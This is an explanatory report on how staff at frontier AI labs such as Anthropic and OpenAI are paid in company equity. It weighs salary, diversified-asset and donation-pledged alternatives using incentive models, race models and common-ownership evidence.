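# Paying AI Lab Staff in Cash or Diversified Assets Instead of Their Employer's Equity

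## How AI lab staff are paid and what could replace their shares

The companies that build the most capable AI models pay their researchers and engineers partly in cash and partly in a stake in the company. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the stake has lately been worth far more than the salary. Many of the same people test new models, judge their dangers and argue over when to release them, so the form of their pay may bear on how careful they are. Hence the proposals to pay them in something other than their employer's shares: in salary, in a basket of other assets, or in shares that go to charity. (A 2024 proposal would begin with the staff who evaluate risks, and pay them in cash.)

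### Forms of equity

"Equity" here means any pay whose value follows the employer's share price, whatever its legal form. Lessin's *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It* describes the usual start-up package as a cash salary plus equity that the employee earns over time, mostly options for early employees and restricted stock units for later ones.

An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average fixed price of $2.91, when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). With the shares at $83, each of those options was worth about $80, so in practice it behaved like a share. By contrast, an option with a fixed price of $83 pays only if the shares rise above $83,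 and its holder does no worse if they fall to $10 than if they fall to $80.

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they have stayed long enough. The employee doesn't have to buy the share, so a unit that starts at $83 is still worth about $66 after a 20% fall in the share price.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, which for years had no ordinary stock to give its staff. Staff instead received profit participation units, each a claim on a portion of future profits up to a cap. They sold these units to investors at prices that followed OpenAI's valuation, so this report counts the units as equity. OpenAI moved its staff to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

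Equity of every kind normally vests, meaning it becomes the employee's to keep on a set schedule. In the technology industry, vesting commonly takes four years, often with nothing vesting in the first year. Anthropic's stock starts vesting sooner, after six months, according to what Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon left after four months, with no vested stock.

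Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no open market for them. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale of their shares to investors. In a buyback, the company buys the shares itself. Anthropic ran a buyback in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. People with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A tender offer followed in early 2026 at $350 billion, and fewer employees sold than investors had expected, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). Those who kept their shares did well, as the November listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

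A listing creates an open market, but usually with a lockup, a period in which staff may not sell most of their shares.

### How much the staff hold

At the listing price of $83, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, by the count of Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*. The seven founders are on top of that. A later article, Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, describes the $44 million as the average for non-founder staff, and gives about $433 billion for staff and founders together at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The arithmetic also works without the founders. Besides the 1.8 billion options, Cameron reports just over 1.1 billion other awards to employees, and

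(83 − 2.91) × 1.8 billion + 83 × 1.1 billion ≈ $235 billion.

The founders held about $20 billion each.

The average is a poor guide to the typical employee. The investment firm Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 598 of them, excluding founders, held at least $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half the staff, the median employee had about $10 million. The 598 together had at least $60 billion, a quarter or more of the total. Estimates for recent hires vary widely. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gives $10 million to $35 million for people who joined in the last two years. That range is hard to reconcile with Hill's count, because Anthropic had just over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 buyback, so most of today's staff are recent hires. All these figures are before tax and presumably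 include unvested awards.

The shares' value also changes quickly. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists closing prices of $97.17 on the first trading day and $87.64 on the third. Across 2.9 billion options and units, that is a loss of roughly $28 billion in two sessions, or about $5 million per employee on average.

The best public figure for OpenAI is its average stock pay, which was about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across some 4,000 people. The figure comes from *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Salaries for many roles start a little above $200,000. The $1.5 million is one year's pay, whereas Anthropic's $44 million built up over several years in which the share price rose steeply, so the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is about six times what Google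 paid in stock before its own listing, adjusted for inflation, and competition for researchers is a large part of the reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned no equity in the company as of February 2026.

Staff at Google DeepMind receive stock units in Alphabet, Google's parent, and staff at Meta's AI labs receive them in Meta. Both companies are publicly traded, so employees can sell vested shares in any ordinary trading window without needing a tender offer. More importantly, a three-month delay to one AI model would affect a smaller part of either company's value than it would at Anthropic, where the models are the business. Advertising brings in most of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's, and Alphabet also has a large cloud business. A delay could still affect what employees' shares are worth, since investors now price both companies partly on their progress in AI,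 and a small percentage of a very large grant can be a lot of money.

### When Anthropic's staff may sell

Anthropic's lockup opens in stages, with a separate and longer schedule for the founders. The table combines what Fore and Canelakes report.

| Date | Employees other than founders | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026, the first trading day | up to 10% of their stock | nothing |
| Early 2027, after the results for 2026 | a further 35% | nothing |
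| Mid-May 2027 at the latest (180 days), possibly sooner after first-quarter results | the rest | a portion |
| November 18, 2027 at the latest (365 days), possibly sooner after third-quarter results | already free | the rest |

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that the first stage covered as many as 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. It is not publicly known how many the holders sold. MarketWatch also lists four releases of 303 million to 353 million shares each between December 15 and February 2. The reported staff schedule has no releases on those dates, so most of these shares probably belong to outside investors.

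For someone with $10 million in stock, the schedule frees about $1 million on the first day, $3.5 million after the annual results and the remaining $5.5 million in spring. Many employees can neither sell nor donate the bulk of their stock before spring, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Employees who want to get rid of the exposure therefore can't fully do so until about six months after the listing, when they can choose whether to keep their remaining shares.

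### Why the form of pay might matter

A person who helps decide whether to release, delay or stop a model may lose money by choosing caution. If a researcher holds $10 million in employer shares and earns $1 million a year in cash, a delay that cuts the share price by 20% costs them $2 million, or two years of cash pay. This can influence even an honest person, because release decisions often depend on ambiguous test results. The companies know about this incentive. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the balance between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company" and has compared its approach to driving at 90 miles an hour when 200 is possible. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that the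 company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who elect most of the board.

### Three substitutes

Suppose a lab would ordinarily offer this researcher $2.5 million a year, made up of $1 million in cash and $1.5 million in restricted stock units. The stock figure is OpenAI's 2025 average. Each substitute replaces or redirects the $1.5 million.

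Salary-heavy pay is wholly or mostly cash, with little or no employer equity. Under this arrangement, the researcher receives $2.5 million in cash. To retain staff, as vesting does, the lab can pay $1.5 million of that as a bonus due only after some years of service, provided it fixes the amount in dollars. Lessin argues that the technology industry should rely more on cash bonuses, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Employees on pure salary could still hold voting stock. Anthropic has created a special class of stock for its employees that carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing.

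With index-linked pay, the value follows a basket of other assets. The researcher receives $1 million in cash, and the lab credits $1.5 million a year to an account that tracks a fund and pays out on a vesting schedule. If the fund has gained 10% by the time the money vests, the researcher gets $1.65 million, regardless of how the lab's own shares have performed. The basket could be a broad stock market index or a range of AI companies, including the employer's rivals. The AI basket is closer to what staff now own and may be easier to offer to people who joined because they expect AI to grow.

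Donation-pledged pay keeps the employer's shares but changes who benefits from them. The researcher receives $1 million in cash and $1.5 million in stock units, and commits half of the stock to charity. The shares typically go into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes the gift now and lets the donor recommend grants later. The researcher's own new stake falls to $750,000, and the charity receives at least as much, or more if the employer matches the gift, as Anthropic does. Both stakes still rise and fall with the lab's share price, unlike the cash package or an account tied to other companies. A completed transfer is also more effective than a promise that the donor can withdraw.

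### New grants and shares already held

A pay policy affects only a lab's future grants. At Anthropic, most of the money is in shares that people already own.

The researcher with $10 million in shares would hold $13 million after two more years of ordinary pay, if the price stayed flat and every grant vested on time. If the lab switched all new pay to cash, the stake would stay at $10 million and the 20% fall would cost $2 million instead of $2.6 million, a modest improvement. Selling half of the original shares on the first day would cut the loss to $1.6 million, even if the lab never changed its pay policy. A new hire with no shares has nothing to sell, but switching to cash would prevent the whole $3 million stake that two years of grants would have built up.

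Only a sale or a holding rule, which sets when staff must keep or sell their shares, can change the stakes they already have. Sales have been limited and voluntary so far. Under the terms of Anthropic's 2025 buyback, the researcher could have sold at most $2 million and would have kept $8 million, and the low turnout in 2026 suggests that many employees keep their shares even when offered a chance to sell. A holding rule could remove that choice. According to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, which cites The Information, Anthropic considered making rank-and-file employees sell through preset trading plans, in which the holder fixes the terms of future sales in advance. Companies generally use such plans to avoid insider trading, and a plan need not require anyone to sell much. But a plan that committed staff to steady sales over a year would shrink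 their stakes on a schedule that later release decisions could not change.

A lab usually cannot change unvested grants, which employees have been promised but have not yet earned, on its own. It can offer a swap, such as a dollar in an index-linked account for each dollar of unvested stock. It is hard to guess how many employees would accept, given how few sold shares in early 2026.

The split also follows seniority. Anthropic's largest stakes belong mostly to early employees, who are probably more likely than recent hires to have a say in what the company releases. A change in new pay would affect these early employees the least.

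## What shares in one lab reward, and what cash leaves in place

### The standard example

Take again the researcher with $10 million in employer shares and a cash salary of $1 million a year. Suppose a lone delay, in which their lab slows down for safety while its rivals carry on, cuts the lab's share price by 20% and raises its rivals' share prices by 5%. Suppose a joint pause, in which all the leading labs slow down together, cuts every AI company's share price by 30%. These percentages are assumptions to keep the arithmetic simple, not forecasts.

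The researcher loses $2 million in the lone delay and $3 million in the joint pause. The basic argument for salary-heavy pay is that they would lose nothing in either case if the lab had paid them the same $10 million in cash and they had kept it out of AI stocks.

A lab's share price could plausibly fall if it delayed alone, because a delay postpones revenue and gives customers time to move to a rival. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a near-consensus among AI developers by the summer of 2026 that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

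But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay of its own. On November 30, 2026, the company said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and the shares opened roughly 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed 15.86% higher, at $106.45, according to a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The researcher's $10 million would have become about $11.6 million in a day.

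This was far from a clean test. The shares had dropped below their offer price the week before, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain, and other AI stocks rose too (Alphabet gained 7.4%). News also came out that day that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which may have impressed investors. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, so investors may have known part of the announcement beforehand. Still, investors evidently don't always punish a short delay. The assumed 20% better fits a year's delay during which rivals released better models.

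The 30% fall for a joint pause is also open to dispute. A lab doesn't lose customers to rivals that have also stopped, so its shares might fall by less than in a lone delay, or even rise. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which a slower, safer race can leave every firm better off. A 30% fall would be plausible if the pause were long enough to make investors doubt their growth forecasts for the whole industry.

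### Influence over the decision

The $2 million is the cost of the delay to the researcher. It is not yet the cost of arguing for one, because the lab might have delayed anyway or might ignore the argument. The expected loss from speaking up is

chance that speaking up causes the delay × fall in the share price × value of the shares.

If a written warning has a 2% chance of causing the delay, the researcher's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.20 × $10 million = $40,000, or about two weeks' salary. For someone whose vote has a 50% chance of deciding the matter, the expected loss is $1 million, or a year's salary. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger stakes.

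| Value of employer shares | Loss if the lone delay happens | Expected loss from a warning with a 2% chance of causing it | Expected loss from a vote that decides it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $2 million | $40,000 | $1 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $400,000 | $10 million |

People with large stakes in a lab also tend to have a lot of influence over it. Each Anthropic founder held about $20 billion at the listing, so a 20% fall in the share price would cost each of them $4 billion.

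A joint pause needs the agreement of other labs and perhaps governments, so one employee normally has much less influence over it than over a delay by their own lab alone. If the researcher has a 0.1% chance of bringing about a joint pause, their expected loss is $3,000, even though the pause would cost them more than a lone delay.

Companies grant shares partly to make people work harder, but for most staff the incentive is very weak. Someone with $10 million of a company worth $1.5 trillion owns about one part in 150,000. If their extra work adds $100 million to the company's value, which would be an extraordinary achievement, their shares gain about $670. But a decision to hold back a model could cut the company's value by $300 billion and the same stake by $2 million. Equity therefore gives the few people who decide on releases a strong financial reason to favor release.

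It matters, then, who those few people are. At Anthropic, the trustees who elect most of the board have no financial stake in the company. The founders share control of 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a special share with no economic rights, according to Anthropic's filing. In principle they could keep those votes without owning anything valuable, but in practice they own a great deal, and the chief executive who announced the November delay is one of the founders. *Principles for the AGI Race*, by the former OpenAI researcher Saunders, asks that decisions of this kind include at least some people without a conflict of interest. Paying a few members of a release committee in cash would meet that standard at little cost, though it would do less if the shareholders on the committee could always outvote them.

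Small stakes may still affect a company's morale. A 20% fall from the listing price would cost Anthropic's staff about $46 billion, or almost $9 million each on average. Leaders considering a delay have to expect disappointment and perhaps resignations, even if no employee lobbies against it.

Owning shares could also bias employees' judgment in the same direction, even if none of them calculates an expected loss. Suppose a thousand employees each estimate the danger of a model, and owning shares leads each of them to put it 10% too low. Averaging their estimates cancels the random errors, but the average is still 10% too low. An employee with an ordinary worry may then drop it because colleagues consider it excessive. The theory can't settle whether owning shares biases people this way, or by how much, so that has to be tested empirically.

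### A job with two tasks

Employers often can't measure everything they want from an employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and they introduce it with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking or writing. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items but of worse quality, or neglect the machines they share.

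In the simplest version, a worker divides their time between a task the employer can measure, which takes *m* hours, and one it can't, which takes *s* hours. The employer sees only *x*, an imperfect measure of the first task, and pays

wage = β + αx,

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker is happy to work a certain number of hours for the salary alone, and an hour of either task is equally tiring. The unmeasured task is also vital, so that if *s* = 0 the job is worth nothing to the employer, however large *m* is.

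If the employer sets α even slightly above zero, an hour on the measured task earns the worker more than an hour on the other task for the same effort. They spend all their time on the measured task, *s* falls to zero and the employer gets nothing of value. With α at zero, the worker doesn't care how they divide their hours, so the employer can ask for some of each. The best contract is therefore a flat salary. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on the usual objection to incentive pay, that it exposes staff to bad luck.

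At an AI lab, the measured task might be making a model more capable and getting it to customers, and the unmeasured task would be looking for dangers. A thorough search that finds nothing looks the same as a careless one, at least until something goes wrong. Shares act as a bonus for the measured task, because the share price can respond within minutes to a strong new model, while investors rarely know how well a team tested it.

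The flat-salary result is extreme because this imaginary worker abandons the vital task for any bonus at all. Few researchers would. In a less rigid version of the model, a worker who takes up more of the measured task gives up only some of the other. If risk doesn't matter, the best bonus rate per measured hour is

α = value of an extra measured hour − k × value of an extra unmeasured hour,

where k is the number of unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured hour. Say an hour of capability work is worth $300 to the lab, an hour of safety work is worth $400, and each extra hour of the first displaces half an hour of the second. The best rate is then $300 − 0.5 × $400 = $100, a third of what the lab would pay if it ignored safety. If an hour of safety work were worth $600, the best rate would be zero.

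The same formula supports stronger incentives when one task makes the other easier, because k is then negative and the best rate rises above $300. Some alignment work may help the product in this way, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The case for weaker incentives is strongest for work that competes with the product for time, such as a long search for rare but catastrophic failures.

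Besides flat pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak incentives. For a lab, this would mean equity for the product engineers and cash for the people who test models for danger, much like the 2024 proposal to begin with risk evaluators. Splitting jobs doesn't work for the release decision, because somebody has to weigh the product against the danger.

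Rules can also serve some of the purposes of pay. The model implies that an employer should restrict what staff may do when it can't measure and reward what it wants from them. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to try such a rule, under which it would wait 14 days after training a significantly more powerful model before using it to help develop the next one. This would limit the speed of development whatever assets the staff own, although shareholders may still decide whether to keep the rule.

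The model applies less directly to shares than to a bonus. In the model, the worker's own effort moves the measure, but an ordinary engineer's effort barely moves the share price. A $50,000 bonus for launching on time would probably distort that engineer's work far more than $10 million in stock does. A lab that replaced equity with launch bonuses could therefore make the distortion worse. The model fits executives and members of a release committee much better, because their choices move the price.

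Another limit is that "value" here means value to the employer, so harm to outsiders counts only if the employer chooses to count it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. They could therefore reasonably prefer weak incentives even where carelessness would be profitable, which a board that looked only at profit would have less reason to do.

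### Whether share prices reward care

A lab's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn over many years, not just how many models it releases, and an accident could reduce those earnings. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider workers who own the equipment they use. These workers have good reason to look after it, and may even be too cautious with it. A lab's reputation is a similar asset, and employees with shares own a small part of it.

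Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways a misbehaving AI model can hurt investors, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. If a scandal halves the share price, the researcher with $10 million in shares loses $5 million, while a colleague who has only ever been paid in cash loses none of their savings. Equity therefore gives staff a financial reason to prevent scandals, and salary-heavy pay removes most of it. That reason should be especially strong at a company like Anthropic, which sells itself partly on safety. According to 정, one interpretation of the November rally was that the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

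How much care the shares reward depends on what that care costs. Suppose a lab that delays alone to run a round of tests sees its share price fall 20%, while skipping the tests risks a scandal that would cut the price by 50%. For a shareholder, the delay is financially worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a scandal by at least 40 percentage points (20 ÷ 50). If the tests lowered the share price by just 1%, a reduction of two points would be enough. Shares can therefore reward much ordinary security and reliability work, along with short delays that investors hardly notice. They provide much less incentive for an expensive delay over an uncertain danger, which is the case that worries most advocates of cash pay.

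The incentive is weaker still when the harm falls on outsiders. If an accident does $1 trillion of damage and a company worth $1.5 trillion pays $150 billion of that in compensation, it loses a tenth of its value, and the researcher's shares fall by $1 million. The other $850 billion falls on people who may own no shares in the lab, and it affects the share price only if it leads to lost sales or new regulation.

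Shares also can't fall below zero. Damage of $10 trillion would cost this company's shareholders no more than damage of $1.5 trillion, because either would make their shares worthless. Insurance is unlikely to cover the rest. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

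For a danger that severe, the share price is a very poor guide to whether to release a model. If the researcher delays the release, their $10 million in shares falls to $8 million. If the lab releases the model, they keep $10 million unless a catastrophe makes the shares worthless. Release therefore has the higher expected value for their shares unless it adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Almost everyone would refuse a far smaller risk, but they would do so to protect their own lives and other people's, which they would value just as much if they held no shares.

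Competition can also discourage a lab from slowing down. In a race model from the University of Chicago, a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it, so a lab that drops out gives up its chance of winning but is still exposed to its rivals' accidents. Firms may then keep racing even when the technology they are racing to build has negative expected value. The model assumes an enormous prize for the first firm to reach human-level AI, and a smaller prize would weaken the result. If the assumption is roughly right, a lab's shares can carry a large risk of catastrophe without giving that lab much reason to slow down.

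The model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Cash pay might make such a commitment easier to believe, because the people who have to keep it wouldn't lose millions by doing so. This is a speculative extension of the model, and cash pay would have this effect only if rivals knew what the lab's decision-makers owned.

### What remains under salary

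An employee without shares can still lose their job. Suppose the researcher takes the salary-heavy package of $2.5 million a year in cash and no stock. If the lab delays alone, its revenue falls and some staff may be dismissed. If the delay raises the researcher's chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and an equally good job takes a year to find, the expected loss of future salary is 0.10 × $2.5 million = $250,000. The expected loss is the same under the ordinary package ($100,000 in salary and $150,000 in new stock), so switching to cash doesn't change it.

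The expected loss of $250,000 is far below the $2 million loss on the shares, but it could be larger in a joint pause because other labs would probably stop hiring at the same time. If the job search took two years, the expected loss on the $2.5 million package would double to $500,000.

A person can also suffer for giving a warning even if the lab ignores it. Suppose an unwelcome warning carries a 5% chance that managers push the researcher out, again for a year without pay. The expected loss is $125,000, about three times the $40,000 the researcher would expect to lose on $10 million in shares by giving a warning with a 2% chance of success. Switching to cash doesn't reduce this loss either. The 5% is invented, but any chance of dismissal above 1.6% would cost the researcher more than the expected loss on the shares. For staff with little influence over releases, protection against retaliation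 may therefore matter more than the form of their pay. Savings would also help, since someone who has sold $10 million in shares and put the money in the bank can afford to lose a job.

A yearly bonus that depends on revenue or launches would bring back much of the incentive that the lab removed by replacing equity. A deferred bonus of a fixed dollar amount is safer. The researcher receives all of it even if the share price falls 20%, and loses it only if they leave early or the lab can't pay. This gives them a financial interest in the lab's survival, but not in its growing as fast as possible. If a long delay threatened to bankrupt the lab, though, they would again have a financial reason to avoid the delay.

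Promotion is harder than pay to separate from a lab's growth, because a lab that doubles in size needs many new managers. Managers may also find it easier to promote someone who launched a popular model than someone who argued for holding one back, because only the launch is visible. To correct for that, the lab would have to change how it judges people as well as how it pays them.

Status and loyalty don't depend on the pay package either. Researchers may enjoy working at the lab with the best model and may not want to let down colleagues who have spent a year building it. Many also believe the world is better off if their lab stays ahead. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September 2026 that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, although he also called building it too fast reckless. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's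 prospectus presents using AI to build better AI as necessary to keep up with rivals, and treats slowing frontier development as something the whole industry would have to do together. A month later, the company did delay training on its own, but only by some weeks. An employee who accepts this reasoning may think a longer delay by their lab alone would endanger its mission, even if they own no shares.

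## Holdings spread across the AI sector or the whole market

If their employer delays alone, staff lose much less money with index-linked pay than with employer equity, whether the pay follows a basket of AI companies or a broad stock market fund. In a joint pause, they lose as much with the basket as with employer equity, and about half as much with the broad fund.

### The same researcher with a basket

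If the researcher's $10 million moves from the employer's shares into an AI-sector basket, $2.5 million is in the employer and $7.5 million is in its rivals. If the employer alone delays, its shares fall 20% and its rivals' shares rise 5%, so the researcher loses $500,000 and gains $375,000. The net loss is $125,000, compared with $2 million when all the money was in the employer. A joint pause lowers the whole basket by 30%, so it still costs the researcher $3 million.

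The result for a lone delay depends heavily on the employer's weight in the basket. If that weight is *w*, the basket changes in value by

−0.20*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.05 − 0.25*w*,

which is zero when *w* is one fifth. Below that, the researcher makes money when their own lab falls behind. With no employer shares at all, they would gain $500,000 from a lone delay. They would gain just as much if the lab fell behind because they did their job badly, so few employers would want to offer such a basket. The neutral weight also moves with the assumptions. If rivals' shares rose by only 1%, it would be about 5%.

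For most staff, the basket removes nearly all of the financial cost of speaking up about their own lab. The expected loss from a warning with a 2% chance of causing a delay at their lab alone drops from $40,000 to $2,500. The basket doesn't change the expected loss from arguing for a joint pause, which is $3,000 for someone with a 0.1% chance of bringing one about. A chief executive who negotiates with rivals or lobbies governments might have a 10% chance, which would make the expected loss $300,000 on the same $10 million.

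The basket might still help a joint pause get started. A lab that agrees to stop runs the risk that the others carry on, which would cost the researcher $2 million with employer shares but $125,000 with the basket. Basket holders can therefore more easily accept the risk that a rival cheats, although they lose the full $3 million if everyone keeps the agreement.

### How much AI is in a broad index

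A broad index sounds like a way out of the industry, but AI now makes up a large part of the American stock market. Forty-one AI-related companies accounted for 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in October 2026, according to Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*. If those companies fall 30% in a joint pause and all other shares hold still, the researcher loses

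$10 million × 0.4868 × 0.30 ≈ $1.46 million.

This is almost half the loss on the AI basket. The list of 41 companies, which Bianco took from a J.P. Morgan classification, is broad. It includes 29 companies directly involved in AI, four makers of capital equipment and eight utilities, and the utilities would probably fall by less than 30%. But the count predates Anthropic's listing, and AI's share of the index will rise if Anthropic is added. Each further ten percentage points of AI in the index would add $300,000 to the loss.

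The loss would also depend on shares outside AI, which might rise or fall. Bianco also found that the two halves of the index had lately moved in slightly opposite directions, but a correlation from ordinary months is weak evidence about a shock of this size. If investors moved their money out of AI and the rest of the market rose 5%, the loss would shrink to about $1.2 million. But many other companies' share prices may already include gains they expect from using AI. If those prices fell 10%, the loss would grow to nearly $2 million.

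| How the researcher holds $10 million | Lone delay | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Employer shares | −$2 million | −$3 million |
| AI-sector basket, a quarter in the employer | −$125,000 | −$3 million |
| AI-sector basket without the employer | +$500,000 | −$3 million |
| Broad index that doesn't include the employer | up to +$243,000 | −$1.46 million |
| Broad index with the 41 AI-related companies removed | 0 | 0 |
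| Cash | 0 | 0 |

The $243,000 gain depends on all 41 companies benefiting from the employer's delay as its rivals do. The true figure is probably much smaller, because chipmakers and utilities sell to every lab, including the one that has slowed down. The zeros for the index without AI again depend on other share prices staying the same. A lab that wanted to pay staff in stocks without rewarding them for the growth of AI could use a fund that tracks such an index.

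### Winning a race and finishing it early

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. One parameter measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, and a team should mind less if it holds the rival's shares.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a smaller μ makes it easier to win by taking fewer precautions.

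In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1, and doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0.

The model then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All the teams therefore choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

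*s* = μ/(*en*),

and the teams choose full safety if μ is at least *en*. With five teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all capabilities are public, the leading team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at 1. The chance of disaster for five teams with μ = 1 is then as follows.

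| Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Cross-holdings, meaning shares that each team's staff hold in the other teams, should also lower enmity.

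Suppose there are five equally valuable labs, and the winner's shares become very valuable while the others' become worthless. People who own only their own lab's shares get nothing if a rival wins, so their *e* is 1. The researcher with the AI-sector basket has $2.5 million in their own lab and $1.875 million in each of the four rivals. A rival's win pays them 75% as much as a win by their own lab, so their *e* is 0.25. If the people who chose the safety level at all five labs held such baskets and cared only about money, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 20% in the first column, and by less in the other two.

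That is surely too optimistic. People who race for prestige, or because they distrust the other labs, will still mind a rival's win whatever they own. If money accounts for half of a team's enmity and the other half stays at its maximum, the basket lowers *e* only to 0.625, and the chance of disaster in the first column is still 68%. All the labs would also have to change their pay. If only one did, its staff would probably take more precautions, making one of the four labs that hadn't changed more likely to win.

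The model also gives a team the same payoff whether it wins next year or in twenty years, so a slowdown that held every team back equally wouldn't reduce anyone's payoff. In the standard example, the same slowdown costs the basket holder $3 million. Given its assumptions, the model is good evidence that cross-holdings weaken the wish to beat other labs, but it can't show how strongly a basket rewards faster progress by the whole industry.

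### Airlines with the same shareholders

Studies of real companies offer some evidence on whether owning shares in a firm's rivals softens competition. Large investment funds often hold shares in several competitors, which economists call common ownership. If one airline cuts its fares to take passengers from another, an investor who owns shares in both gains on one holding and loses on the other, and the two airlines together earn less per ticket.

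The effect should depend on how much weight a firm's managers give to a rival's profits when they act for their own shareholders. The usual formula for the weight that firm A gives to firm B is

weight = sum of (control of A × stake in B) ÷ sum of (control of A × stake in A),

where each sum runs over all the shareholders. Let two investors each own half of A, with equal control, and let one of them also own half of B. The weight is then (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so A's managers should count a dollar of B's profit as 50 cents of their own. This weight plays the same part as 1 − *e* in the race model.

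Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested the idea on US domestic airlines by treating each route as a separate market and comparing changes in common ownership with changes in fares. Fares on the average route were about 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership, in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers tended to fall as common ownership rose, which makes it less likely that fares were higher because funds had bought into airlines where they expected demand to grow.

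In a second test, Azar and colleagues used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another asset manager. Airlines were a tiny part of what either company managed, so the deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with fares. The estimates imply that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10–12%, and that the deal itself added about half a percent.

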